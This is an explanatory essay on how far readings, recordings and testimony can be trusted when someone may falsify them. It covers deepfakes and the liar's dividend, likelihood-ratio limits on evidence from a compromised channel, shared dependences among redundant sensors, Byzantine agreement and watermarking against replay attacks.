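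Testers can partly overcome this by making the test hard to distinguish from normal use. At LIGO, the analysts did not know whether the secret test signal was real. The engineers who drove the diesel cars around California instead measured the exhaust during normal use. Both methods fail if the adversary learns when a test is coming.

A disagreement between two instruments does not show which one is wrong, so a smaller version of the regress returns. The five-degree gap between Charles de Gaulle and neighbouring stations could in principle have meant that all the neighbours had failed to record a real warm spell. Investigators looked for a particular source of error, as Franklin recommends. The drop in humidity and the physical findings on the instrument pointed to interference at the station, and investigators could use both without already knowing the true temperature.

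### Relying on the people behind an instrument

It makes sense to blame a neighbour for giving you false information, but not a thermometer. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg once thought that this made trust in instruments a largely personal matter between a reader and an object. According to Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), he later changed his mind and stressed that people design, operate and maintain instruments. A reader who believes a thermometer depends on all of these people, usually without knowing who they are.

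*Epistemically engineered environments* (Goldberg, 2017) examines what people who read an instrument are entitled to expect of those who maintain it. One example, from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, is someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Their belief about the time is true by luck, and many philosophers would say it is also justified, because people normally have good reason to trust clocks. Goldberg thinks whether it is justified depends on the surrounding practice. If people are entitled to expect somebody to keep the clock running, and nobody did, that failure can undermine the belief's justification even though the person looking at the clock did nothing wrong.

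On this view, people who believed the air readings from Xi'an may have lacked justification, because they were entitled to expect officials to keep cotton out of the samplers. The Paris thermometer is harder to judge. Pilots and bettors could both expect the weather service to maintain and calibrate it, but it is less clear that bettors could expect anyone to guard it against other bettors.

Goldberg's account helps an investigator mainly by showing whose conduct to examine, including the manufacturer, the operator and whoever has a key to the station. It does not show which of them is honest. He suggests that familiarity with a well-established practice can justify believing that people are probably following its rules. That inference is weaker when people gain by breaking the rules, as the officials in Xi'an did.

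### Recordings and testimony

Much of what people know comes from testimony, meaning what others tell them. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. One is that they sometimes expose a false statement after it is made. Richard Nixon, for example, denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up. He resigned within weeks of having to hand over a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry.

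Recordings also influence people before they speak. Anyone who describes a public event knows that a phone or security camera may have recorded it, and so has a reason to be accurate. Rini considers this effect more important, and she calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they let people catch errors in testimony.

Rini thinks recordings can correct testimony because they resemble perception. A viewer normally does not have to trust a photographer in the way they have to trust a painter. If deepfakes become common, viewers will have to ask who supplied a recording and whether that person is honest. The recording then becomes one more piece of testimony, and Rini argues that it can no longer correct the rest. She mainly fears that people will stop believing recordings in general, which would give witnesses less reason to tell the truth.

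Two matching videos from an unknown source are weaker evidence than they were in 2016, because machine learning makes such fakes much easier to produce. Rini uses an incident from that year to partly answer the objection that testimony has survived a long history of altered photographs. Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm and said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing partly because hardly anyone could have faked two matching recordings so quickly.

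Don Fallis, another American philosopher, gives a less dramatic account of the damage deepfakes do. In *Seeing is not believing*, he describes video as often the next best thing to being present. In a longer paper, which Diamantis and colleagues quote, he says that a signal carries information about an event if it is more likely when the event happened than when it did not. The bigger the difference, the more information the signal carries. Deepfakes make a video of an event more likely to exist when the event never happened, so every video, including a genuine one, carries somewhat less information.

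The size of this loss is in dispute. *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves* accepts that deepfakes produce more false positives but suggests the threat may be negligible. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes both Fallis's claim about videos in general and the special role Rini gives to recordings. Keith Raymond Harris, whom Diamantis and colleagues also discuss, points out that a video's value depends on its source as well as its content. Anonymous fakes, however numerous, need not lower the value of footage that a broadcaster's own crew filmed, but the broadcaster still has to decide whether to believe footage that strangers send in.

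Habgood-Coote thinks Rini starts from a mistaken account of photography. He argues that viewers always relied on a practice in which photographers, editors and publishers followed certain rules and punished those who broke them, so photographs never let people perceive events without trusting others. Deepfakes make violations more common and the practice less reliable, but he sees this as a change of degree.

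The history he recounts supports his view. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert hired actors to pose as executioners and victims, replaced their heads with those of real people, and sold the montages as genuine pictures of atrocities. Filmmakers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898 with toy boats. In 1884 one writer claimed that newspapers altered every photograph to some degree before printing it. Press photographers later made faking a professional disgrace, and readers came to trust them more.

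Habgood-Coote also discusses a distortion built into photography, which required no tampering with individual pictures. Until the 1980s, manufacturers and printers calibrated colour film and its processing for white skin, so photographs often hid the faces of people with dark skin in shadow.

Part of his argument now looks dated. In 2023 he could point to clumsy deepfakes, such as one of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, whose head sat off-centre on his neck. AI-generated video has improved a lot since then. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability. His claim about social rules does not depend on fakes being bad, but Diamantis and colleagues object that nobody can enforce a rule against undetectable fakes. They add that people in a lawsuit are rarely professional photographers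 and may have a lot to gain from cheating.

### When the adversary owns the camera

The debate about deepfakes is mostly about people who forge recordings, but an adversary may instead control the instrument that makes genuine ones. Diamantis and colleagues report that in 2018 researchers showed how to doctor footage from police body cameras. If a police force controls the cameras and the stored footage, the recordings are a poor check on its officers' testimony. An officer who wants to hide something may not need a deepfake, since turning the camera off is easier.

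Rini's backstop therefore depended on independence from the start. Nixon controlled the recorder and the tapes, but the tape that incriminated him was still convincing, partly because he had no reason to forge evidence against himself. Another tape had a gap of 18 and a half minutes, which was suspicious because he had both control of the tape and a reason to interfere with it. Resemblance to perception doesn't explain why the first tape was convincing or why the second was suspicious.

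By Fallis's definition, the screens at Natanz carried no information about the pressure during the pressure attack, because they showed normal pressure whether or not it was normal. The quality of the sensors made no difference. If the attackers had controlled the screens but still let some genuine readings through, a reading of dangerous pressure would have been worth taking seriously, since they had no reason to fake one. A reading that goes against the interests of whoever controls the channel can therefore be good evidence, even if readings that suit them are nearly useless.

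In such a case, whether somebody had the motive and access to falsify this particular video also matters more than the overall share of videos that are fake. Putting numbers on these judgements requires some probability theory.

Habgood-Coote's rules work best on people who would lose something if caught. A newspaper photographer risks a career, but an anonymous bettor can delete their account, and a foreign government may not care what photographers think. Still, rules and institutions are the reason there were auditors to catch the fraud in Xi'an.

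### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people who want to deny something true. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can escape blame by calling it a deepfake.

Such denials do not always work. Rini describes Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, whom a reporter accused of sexual harassment in 2018. When the reporter released an audio recording, he said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public was unconvinced, and he soon had to resign. Diamantis and colleagues recall that in 2024 Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake.

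People can also doubt genuine recordings when nobody is lying. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view for months. When a video of him appeared, some opponents said that it was machine-generated and that he was dead. Rini thinks the video was probably real, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for true material that audiences reject in this way. The dismissal of real pictures of victims at Minab, in Iran, seems to have been similar.

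*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quantifies the liar's dividend. For a genuine recording without a digital signature, the dividend is one minus the probability an observer would assign to the recording being genuine. If voters think there is an 80 percent chance that such a recording is real, the politician in it gets a dividend of 20 percent. The dividend depends on how common people believe fakes to be, so exaggerated warnings about deepfakes could increase it even if no one makes another fake.

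There is still limited evidence on how much liars gain by dismissing true reports as false. In the most direct test, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician dismiss the story as false. The denials raised support for the politician when the report was in writing but were largely ineffective against video. However, the experiments took place before the video generators of 2025 and 2026 existed, and people may find such denials more believable now.

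Newer studies mostly address related questions. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes reached only small audiences, though highly realistic fabricated images got more engagement than most of the other political categories. This suggests fakes did not shape online attention much during the election. But the study counted fakes, so it does not measure how often people dismissed something real.

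Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment in which viewers who were unsure whether a deepfake was real had less trust in news on social media afterwards than viewers who were sure, even after the researchers accounted for earlier levels of trust. The researchers did not measure whether this loss of trust helped anyone caught on a genuine recording.

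A defendant's claim that a recording is fake can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges, presumably because the prosecution has to spend time and money answering it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers hypothetical cases before the International Criminal Court, such as a commander who says that somebody cloned his voice on a recording of an unlawful order. These examples do not show how often defendants have tried this or succeeded.

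A specific denial at least gives investigators something to check. If the commander says he was in another city at the time, or that the original file has a different soundtrack, they can look for a witness or the file. The bare claim that a recording could be fake applies equally to every recording, so it gives no reason to doubt this one more than others.

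## How much a reading is worth if it may be falsified

Suppose an insurer has promised to pay a riverside factory if the river rises above a certain mark. The insurer's only evidence is a gauge that sends it the water level every minute. How strongly should a high reading convince the insurer that there was a flood?

The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the reading arrives. If forecasters give a 20 percent chance of a flood tonight, the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reading is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say the gauge shows high water in 90 percent of floods, and also on 3 percent of nights without a flood, because driftwood has jammed its float. The likelihood ratio is then 90/3, or 30. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are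 the odds after the reading:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 30 = 7.5

Odds of 7.5 to 1 are a probability of 7.5/8.5, or 88 percent.

If a second gauge of the same quality also shows high water, and driftwood jams the two independently, the likelihood ratio is 30 × 30 = 900 and the probability rises to 99.6 percent. If independent accidents are the only source of error, the insurer can get as close to certainty as it likes by installing more gauges.

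### The limit on one channel

The factory's owner would profit from a false flood reading. Let m be the probability that, if there is no flood, somebody has compromised the channel and it shows a convincing flood. "Convincing" means that the data pass every test the insurer will apply to them. Let a be the probability that an honest channel shows the same thing by accident. Then

likelihood ratio = P(data | flood) / P(data | no flood) ≤ 1/(m + a) ≤ 1/m

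The first inequality holds because the numerator is a probability and can't be more than 1. Collecting more readings reduces a, since a long run of accidents is less probable than a short one. It doesn't change m, because someone who controls the channel can send 10,000 false readings almost as easily as one. If m is 1 percent, no amount of data from this gauge can give a likelihood ratio above 100.

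That is plenty when the prior odds are 1 to 4. But suppose the policy covers only a flood so high that engineers expect it about once in 1,000 years. The prior odds for any one year are then about 1 to 1,000, and a perfect-looking record from the gauge raises them to at most 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. Over 100,000 years, there would be about 100 records of real floods and about 1,000 fake records, so only about one flood record in 11 would be real.

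In this example, a flood record has a 91 percent chance of being false, not 1 percent. The 1 percent is the chance of a false flood record in a year without a flood. The chance that a given record is false is much higher because real floods of that size are even rarer than forgeries.

The same arithmetic applies to DNA evidence. If the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion but the chance that a laboratory reports a false match by mistake is one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio is about 10,000, and making a coincidental match even less likely would barely raise it.

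Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, derive a limit of this form for computers that test whether a number is prime, as many encryption systems must. Each round of the usual test catches a non-prime number at least three times in four, so k rounds wrongly accept one with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory fault could alter the program so that it accepts everything. If the probability of such a fault is p, the probability of wrongly accepting a number is

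4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p ≥ p

For a computer that runs for a month between restarts, they estimate p at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. In theory, 64 rounds reduce the test's own error to about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. But that error is already about as small as p after 21 rounds, so the other 43 rounds reduce the total error by less than half. Error-correcting memory helps far more, because it reduces p.

The limit also applies to normal readings. If somebody would hide a real flood with probability m, a normal reading can't favour "no flood" by more than a factor of 1/m. The probabilities of faking a flood and hiding one can be very different for the same gauge, since a factory owner who gets paid for floods has no reason to hide one.

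### Claims less probable than fraud

If a claim is less probable beforehand than a convincing forgery, data from the suspect channel alone can't make it more likely than not. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an extreme example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). In a published telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart tried 37,100 times to identify a hidden card, with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly each time. Luck alone should have given her about 7,420 correct answers, plus or minus 77, but her reported score was 9,410.

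If luck and telepathy were the only explanations for Stewart's reported score, the probability of telepathy would be 0.999..., with more than 100 nines. But the experimenters might have made recording errors or left out her bad days, somebody might have invented the data, or Stewart might have used a small mirror. Any of these could produce the score about as easily as telepathy. Jaynes puts the prior odds of telepathy at about one in 10 billion. If deception of some kind had a prior probability of one in 1,000, it would still be about 10 million times more probable than telepathy after the experiment. Another 37,100 guesses reported by the same people would not change that ratio. Jaynes notes that later evidence also pointed to deception.

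### Two channels and what they share

To get past the limit, the insurer needs a second channel, such as another gauge upstream. Suppose each gauge has an m of 1 percent, and falsification of one doesn't make falsification of the other more likely. The probability that both show a false flood is then 1 percent of 1 percent, so together they can give a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which raises the probability of the once-in-1,000-years flood to about 91 percent. This is a numerical version of Hacking's argument from coincidence.

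Now suppose both gauges send their data through the same contractor, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that someone there falsifies both. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.005, or 200, so the probability of a flood rises to about 17 percent at most. Adding the second gauge then helps no more than halving the first gauge's m would.

| Gauges that agree on a flood | Chance that all show a false flood | Highest likelihood ratio | Probability of a flood, from prior odds of 1 to 1,000 |
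|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 100 | 9% |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 10,000 | 91% |
| Two, with a 0.01% chance of joint falsification | about 0.02% | about 5,000 | 83% |
| Two, with a 0.5% chance of joint falsification | about 0.5% | about 200 | 17% |
| Ten, with a 0.5% chance of joint falsification | about 0.5% | about 200 | 17% |
| Three, independent | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The eight extra gauges in the fifth row add almost nothing, because all ten share a contractor. Replacing the contractor for one gauge would help more than buying the other eight. Even a joint risk of one in 10,000 doubles the chance that two otherwise independent gauges are both false.

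An insurer can count gauges but has to guess what they have in common, so people tend to overestimate how much agreement between them is worth as evidence.

### Agreement that is too good

Gunn and colleagues show that more data from a compromised channel can lower confidence, whereas in the cases so far it made no difference. They imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70 percent of British pots and 30 percent of Italian ones. But 1 percent of pots come from workshops that added the element to the clay. Those pots test positive 90 percent of the time wherever they were made, and half of them are British.

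When a pot is tested repeatedly for British origin, the first few positive results make that origin more probable, and confidence peaks at about 95 percent after five. If every further test is also positive, confidence falls towards 50 percent. An uncontaminated British pot should occasionally test negative, so a long run of positives suggests contamination, and the test can't show where a contaminated pot was made. Gunn and colleagues' formula gives a 99.8 percent probability of British origin after 14 positives in 20 tests, but only 62 percent after 20 in 20.

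Confidence falls only because contaminated pots test positive more consistently than uncontaminated British ones. A contaminated pot tests positive 90 percent of the time and an uncontaminated British pot 70 percent, so contamination makes a run of n positives (0.9/0.7)ⁿ times more probable. For 20 tests that is a factor of about 150, enough to outweigh the rarity of contamination. If uncontaminated British pots tested positive 95 percent of the time, a long run of positives would be evidence against contamination, and confidence would keep rising.

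An adversary who understands this can make falsified results as noisy as genuine ones. Suppose the 1 percent of pots that are doctored test positive 70 percent of the time, just as undoctored British pots do. The test then can't distinguish the two, so confidence never falls. It levels off at 99 percent, which is what the 1/m limit gives for even prior odds and an m of 1 percent.

| Positive results in a row | Probability of British origin if doctored pots test positive 90% of the time | The same if they test positive 70% of the time |
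|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% |
| 5 | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 62% | 99% |
| 30 | 51% | 99% |

Suspiciously perfect data can reveal a forgery, but a careful forger can make data look natural. The attackers at Natanz did this with readings they had recorded from the plant's own sensors, which already contained real noise.

How far confidence falls depends on how often the claim is true when the process has failed. If 80 percent of contaminated pots were British, confidence would fall towards 80 percent. It could fall much further if the evidence were deliberately forged, because people rarely forge evidence of something that really happened. If nearly all doctored pots were Italian, a long enough run of positives would be strong evidence that the pot was Italian.

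Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a row of people. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent. They also assume that some parades are biased, for example because the suspect looks conspicuous or the staff steer the witness, and that 90 percent of witnesses then pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1 percent of parades are biased and half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 percent when three witnesses all pick the suspect, and falls to about 59 percent when ten do.

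The model assumes that a biased parade misleads every witness in the same way, although the police might run it properly for some and not for others. It also leaves out how sure each witness is. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* finds that confidence predicts accuracy when the police run the parade well and the witness's memory is fresh, so a few confident witnesses might justify more certainty than the model gives. But confidence does little to protect against a biased parade. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* reports that witnesses in biased parades chose the suspect too often and with high confidence, so a standard statistical model overestimated the probability of guilt.

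The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that fits this reasoning. It tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted any defendant they unanimously found guilty. The Talmud instead explains the rule by saying that the judges had to wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues calculate that the rule would have made wrongful convictions much rarer, though they admit that judges who talk to each other are not independent. Anyone who had bribed the court and knew the rule could have evaded it by paying one judge to dissent.

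### Where a value for m could come from

The insurer could estimate m by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that a falsification requires. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the owner is desperate for money, a 50 percent chance that a desperate owner has access to the gauge, a 20 percent chance that such an owner would risk prison, and a 50 percent chance that the falsified data would pass the insurer's tests. The product is 1 percent. If other people could also gain from a false flood, the insurer has to add their chances.

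Some of these numbers are easier to estimate than others. An engineer can inspect the lock on the gauge and find out who has keys, and the size of the payout gives a rough idea of the motive, but willingness to commit a crime is mostly guesswork. The insurer can lower some of the numbers, for instance with a better lock or a test that looks for repeated data.

A clean track record would not prove that forgery is very rare. If somebody faked a flood in 1 percent of years, 300 years of records from similar gauges would still have a 5 percent chance of containing no fakes, even if every forgery were detected.

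When m is uncertain, the insurer should average its possible values before calculating the chance of a real flood. Suppose 0.1 percent and 5 percent seem equally plausible, and the prior odds of a flood are 1 to 1,000. The average m is 2.55 percent, which gives a chance of just under 4 percent. Calculating the chance separately for each value gives 50 percent and 2 percent, and averaging those gives 26 percent. That is too high because it weights the two values equally, although most false records would come from the case where m is 5 percent.

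A harder problem is that adversaries choose when and where to cheat. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) considers when a government should use a double agent or a cracked code. Using one risks revealing it, so it is often better to wait for an important occasion. Axelrod illustrates the trade-off with a dice game in which the player pays to keep waiting for a good roll. On average, accepting any roll earns $7, waiting for at least a three earns $8.25, and holding out for a six loses $3. An adversary with hidden access to a sensor will likewise ignore minor occasions but won't wait indefinitely for a perfect one.

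In a later talk, *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, Axelrod applied this to computer attacks, including Stuxnet. If the target is unlikely to discover an unused weakness in its software, the attacker can wait until the stakes are very large. Such weaknesses sometimes last for years.

This makes average rates of falsification misleading. Suppose a sensor reports on 1,000 days, large sums depend on ten of them, and an adversary falsifies one of those ten. The rate over all 1,000 days is 0.1 percent, which would allow a likelihood ratio of up to 1,000. The rate on the ten days that matter is 10 percent, which limits the ratio to 10. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. A long run of good predictions on minor matters would encourage that overconfidence.

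The prime-number test has the same difficulty. Roughly one in 1,000 numbers of the size cryptographers use is prime, which would be a reasonable prior for a number picked at random. Gunn and colleagues call that prior optimistic for a number supplied by an adversary, who may have picked a non-prime that is especially hard to detect.

People can sometimes reduce the gain from cheating at any one point. Axelrod suggests that negotiators can divide a treaty into stages of similar importance, such as a step-by-step withdrawal of troops, so that neither side ever has an unusually good moment to cheat. The insurer could similarly pay a little more for each extra centimetre of water instead of paying the whole sum at one mark. Pushing a reading just over that mark would then earn the owner very little.

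### What excessive suspicion costs

Setting m too high also does damage. Suppose a town downstream uses the same gauge as a flood warning. Evacuating costs €1 million, and a flood costs €50 million more if the town hasn't evacuated, so evacuating is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flood is above 2 percent. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and a true m of 1 percent, a warning gives a probability of 9 percent, so the town should evacuate even though the warning is probably false. If officials set m at 10 percent to be safe, they will calculate a probability of 1 percent and not evacuate. Ignoring the warning saves €1 million but adds an average of about €4.5 million in flood losses.

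General warnings about unreliable evidence can have this effect. New Jersey courts introduced an instruction telling jurors what makes an eyewitness less reliable, such as identity parades run by an officer who knows who the suspect is. According to *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, the instruction made jurors more sceptical but no better at distinguishing strong identifications from weak ones. In the flood example, this would mean raising m for every gauge, including those that nobody could have reached. Such suspicion also produces the liar's dividend.

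People who reason consistently can end up rejecting the truth. When the French mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. Jaynes recalls that they changed their minds, Laplace included, after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a colleague found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thinks other researchers would have believed a claim of a 50 percent improvement at once. The doubters were convinced after the two distributed free programs that anyone could run on their own data. More results from Jaynes would have been subject to the same limit as the first ones, but he had no control over the doubters' data.

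Armed opponents may also make each other more suspicious. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack, even if both sides calculate rationally. A government that dismisses genuine evidence of the other side's restraint as forged loses one of the few things that could reduce these fears.

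The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote that when the stakes are high enough, people may come to think they should trust nothing, but Axelrod argued that even then they have to trust something. The formula supports Axelrod. Trusting nothing means setting m to 100 percent for every channel, and then no supporting reading can have a likelihood ratio above 1. A government that trusted nothing before a possible attack would have to act on whatever it already believed.

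## Checking sensors against one another

Comparing sensors can guarantee a correct answer only if there is a limit on how many of them an adversary can falsify. Call this limit q, and suppose for now that every sensor measures the same quantity and has no error unless it is falsified.

If an adversary can falsify at most q sensors, then among q + 1 sensors at least one reading is correct. Any false reading will disagree with it, so if all the readings agree, they are all correct. A disagreement doesn't show which reading is true, however. Finding the true value takes 2q + 1 sensors, because the correct readings are then always in the majority.

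Suppose three thermometers hang side by side in air at 17°C.

| Readings (°C) | Possible temperatures if at most one is false | Possible temperatures if at most two are false |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 17, 17, 22 | 17 | 17 or 22 |
| 17, 22, 22 | 22 | 17 or 22 |
| 17, 22, 25 | None | 17, 22 or 25 |

An adversary who controls one thermometer can produce the second row, but the majority is still right. An adversary who controls two can produce the third row, and anyone who assumes that at most one thermometer is false will conclude that it is 22°C. Someone who allows for two false thermometers will know that something is wrong but not what the temperature is. An adversary who controls all three can make them all show 22°C, and comparing them won't reveal the falsification.

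Working thermometers differ slightly, so a strict vote would rarely find two equal readings. The median, or middle reading, is a good substitute. If at most q of 2q + 1 sensors are false, the median can't be higher than every genuine reading, because q + 1 sensors would then have to be false. For the same reason, it can't be lower than all of them. An adversary who controls just one sensor can move the average as far as they like by reporting an extreme enough value.

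### Sensors that measure different things

The sensors in a vehicle or factory usually measure different but connected quantities, from which a computer estimates the state of the system. A common model is

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

Here x is the state, u is the list of control commands, y is the list of readings, and a is the list of false amounts an adversary adds. The matrices A, B and C describe the system. The adversary can use any false amounts, but only on the same q sensors throughout.

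Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved that the computer can recover the state exactly if and only if the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2q were removed. If two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most q sensors wrong, then all but at most 2q sensors would be accurate under both explanations. Those accurate sensors would have to give the same readings in both states. That is impossible if they are enough to determine the state, so only one state can explain the readings.

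Suppose a train has three position sensors and two speed sensors. A position sensor also gives the speed, because the computer can compare its readings from one second to the next, but a speed sensor can't show where the train started. Whichever two sensors we remove, at least one position sensor remains, so the train can tolerate one false sensor. A train with two position sensors and three speed sensors can't tolerate any. If its position sensors always differ by 2 km, all five sensors agree about the speed and nothing shows which position is right.

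Detection alone requires only that the state can still be determined after any q sensors are removed. The town with three power meters meets that condition for q = 1, so its operators could tell that one meter was false but not which one.

Recovery is impossible once half the sensors are false, a limit that Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi had also found in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012). Even below that limit, checking the condition can be slow. With 100 sensors and q = 10, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose the 20 sensors to remove. Exact recovery is also no longer guaranteed when the sensors are noisy, because an adversary can hide a small falsification in the noise.

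### Reaching agreement without a control room

So far, all the readings have gone to one control room. If several computers instead exchange readings and must all reach the same conclusion, a dishonest computer can send different values to different computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this situation as a group of generals, some of them traitors, who must reach a common decision.

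In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave. Lamport and colleagues proved that if the messages are unsigned, coping with q traitors requires at least 3q + 1 generals.

In a group of three generals, one traitor can prevent the loyal generals from agreeing on a plan. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant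 attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received and then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander sends conflicting orders, all three lieutenants get the same three reports and make the same decision.

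| Number of false sensors or traitors | Sensors needed to detect a false reading | Sensors needed to find the true value | Members needed to agree by unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

This method also takes many messages, with 9 needed to pass on one order among four generals and 156 among seven. Settling for rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, doesn't reduce the number of generals required. Fewer are needed if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, because a traitor can't misreport what the commander sent. The loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are.

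### What the sensors have in common

These thresholds assume that the adversary has to falsify each sensor separately, which is often wrong. In his slides on security, Sinopoli, an engineer who works on detecting attacks, lists internet access and insiders among the weaknesses of control systems. An insider with the right password may be able to falsify 50 sensors as easily as one.

One way to find dependences that sensors share is to list, for each sensor, everything and everyone that could change its reading. For a reservoir with five water-level sensors, this means making five lists and looking for entries that appear on more than one.

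| Sensor | How it works | Supplier of its firmware | Data link | Maintained by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Float | X | Radio | Contractor |
| 2 | Water pressure | X | Radio | Contractor |
| 3 | Radar | X | Cable | Contractor |
| 4 | Ultrasound | Y | Cable | Contractor |
| 5 | Float | Z | Cable | Reservoir staff |

Counting sensors alone, a majority vote among five can tolerate two false ones. But supplier X could falsify three with one firmware update, an intruder on the cable could also falsify three, and the contractor could falsify four. Any of these three could outvote the honest sensors. Buying a sixth sensor from supplier X would make things worse. If no supplier, data link or maintainer handled more than two of the five sensors, the majority would still be right even if any one of them were dishonest or compromised.

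Shoukry and Tabuada's argument also applies to sensors that measure different things. Engineers can list every group of sensors that one adversary could falsify, and check that removing any two groups would still leave enough sensors to determine the state. The argument then holds because each of the two rival explanations would involve one falsified group.

Filling in the table is the difficult part. Two brands may contain the same chip, and all five sensors may get the time from GPS, so a false signal could shift the recorded time of a flood. Sensors that have repeatedly stopped working in the same minutes probably share a power supply or a network, but past outages won't reveal a supplier who has behaved well so far. A table of equipment also leaves out shared motives, like those of the officials in Xi'an.

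Sensors based on different physics help when the adversary attacks the sensors themselves. Shoukry and Tabuada mention earlier work by their group and others on falsifying the speed measurements of a car's anti-lock brakes, which can make the driver lose control. An accelerometer doesn't depend on the wheels, so it could catch a sudden false change in speed, but it would be much worse at catching a gradual one because its own errors add up over time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a speed error of 0.6 metres per second after a minute and 36 after an hour.

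Measurements of different quantities can be checked against each other when a physical law relates them. If 0.15 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a closed tank with a floor area of one square metre, the level should rise by 15 cm an hour. An adversary who falsifies the flow reading then has to falsify the level reading to match.

In *Red Pill*, security researcher Connor Bolton argues that combining sensors is not enough, partly because a cheap device may have only one. He suggests that sensors should also report how trustworthy their current readings are, though such reports would not help against an adversary who controls the sensor's software.

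### Secret signals that a recording lacks

Voting among sensors is useless if the adversary replaces every reading with a recording, as the attackers did with the pressure readings at Natanz. In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, Sinopoli compares such an attack to intruders recording a security video and playing it back. In 2009 he and Yilin Mo proposed a way to detect it. The operator adds a small, secret random signal to the control commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. Recorded readings reflect whatever signal was present when they were recorded, not the current one.

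A heated water tank shows how this works. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) uses a similar one-variable model to explain the method. The tank's temperature, measured from its target, follows

y[t + 1] = ay[t] + b(u[t] + e[t]) + w[t]

The controller calculates the ordinary heater command u from the latest reading. The secret signal is e, random disturbances such as draughts are w, and a and b are known constants. If the sensor reports the value z, the detector calculates the mismatch

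r[t] = z[t + 1] − az[t] − b(u[t] + e[t])

With an honest sensor, z equals y and the mismatch is just w. During a replay, the readings contain an old signal e′ and old disturbances w′. The controller responds to the old readings with the same ordinary commands as before, so those cancel, leaving

r[t] = w′[t] + b(e′[t] − e[t])

Without a secret signal, r during a replay would equal w′, which looks exactly like an ordinary disturbance. If the secret signal affects the temperature about as much as the disturbances do, the average of r² is three times as large during a replay as in normal operation. If the noise is normally distributed, an alarm that averages r² over 50 readings and goes off at 1.8 times the usual level would miss about 1 percent of replays and give a false alarm in about one batch in 2,000.

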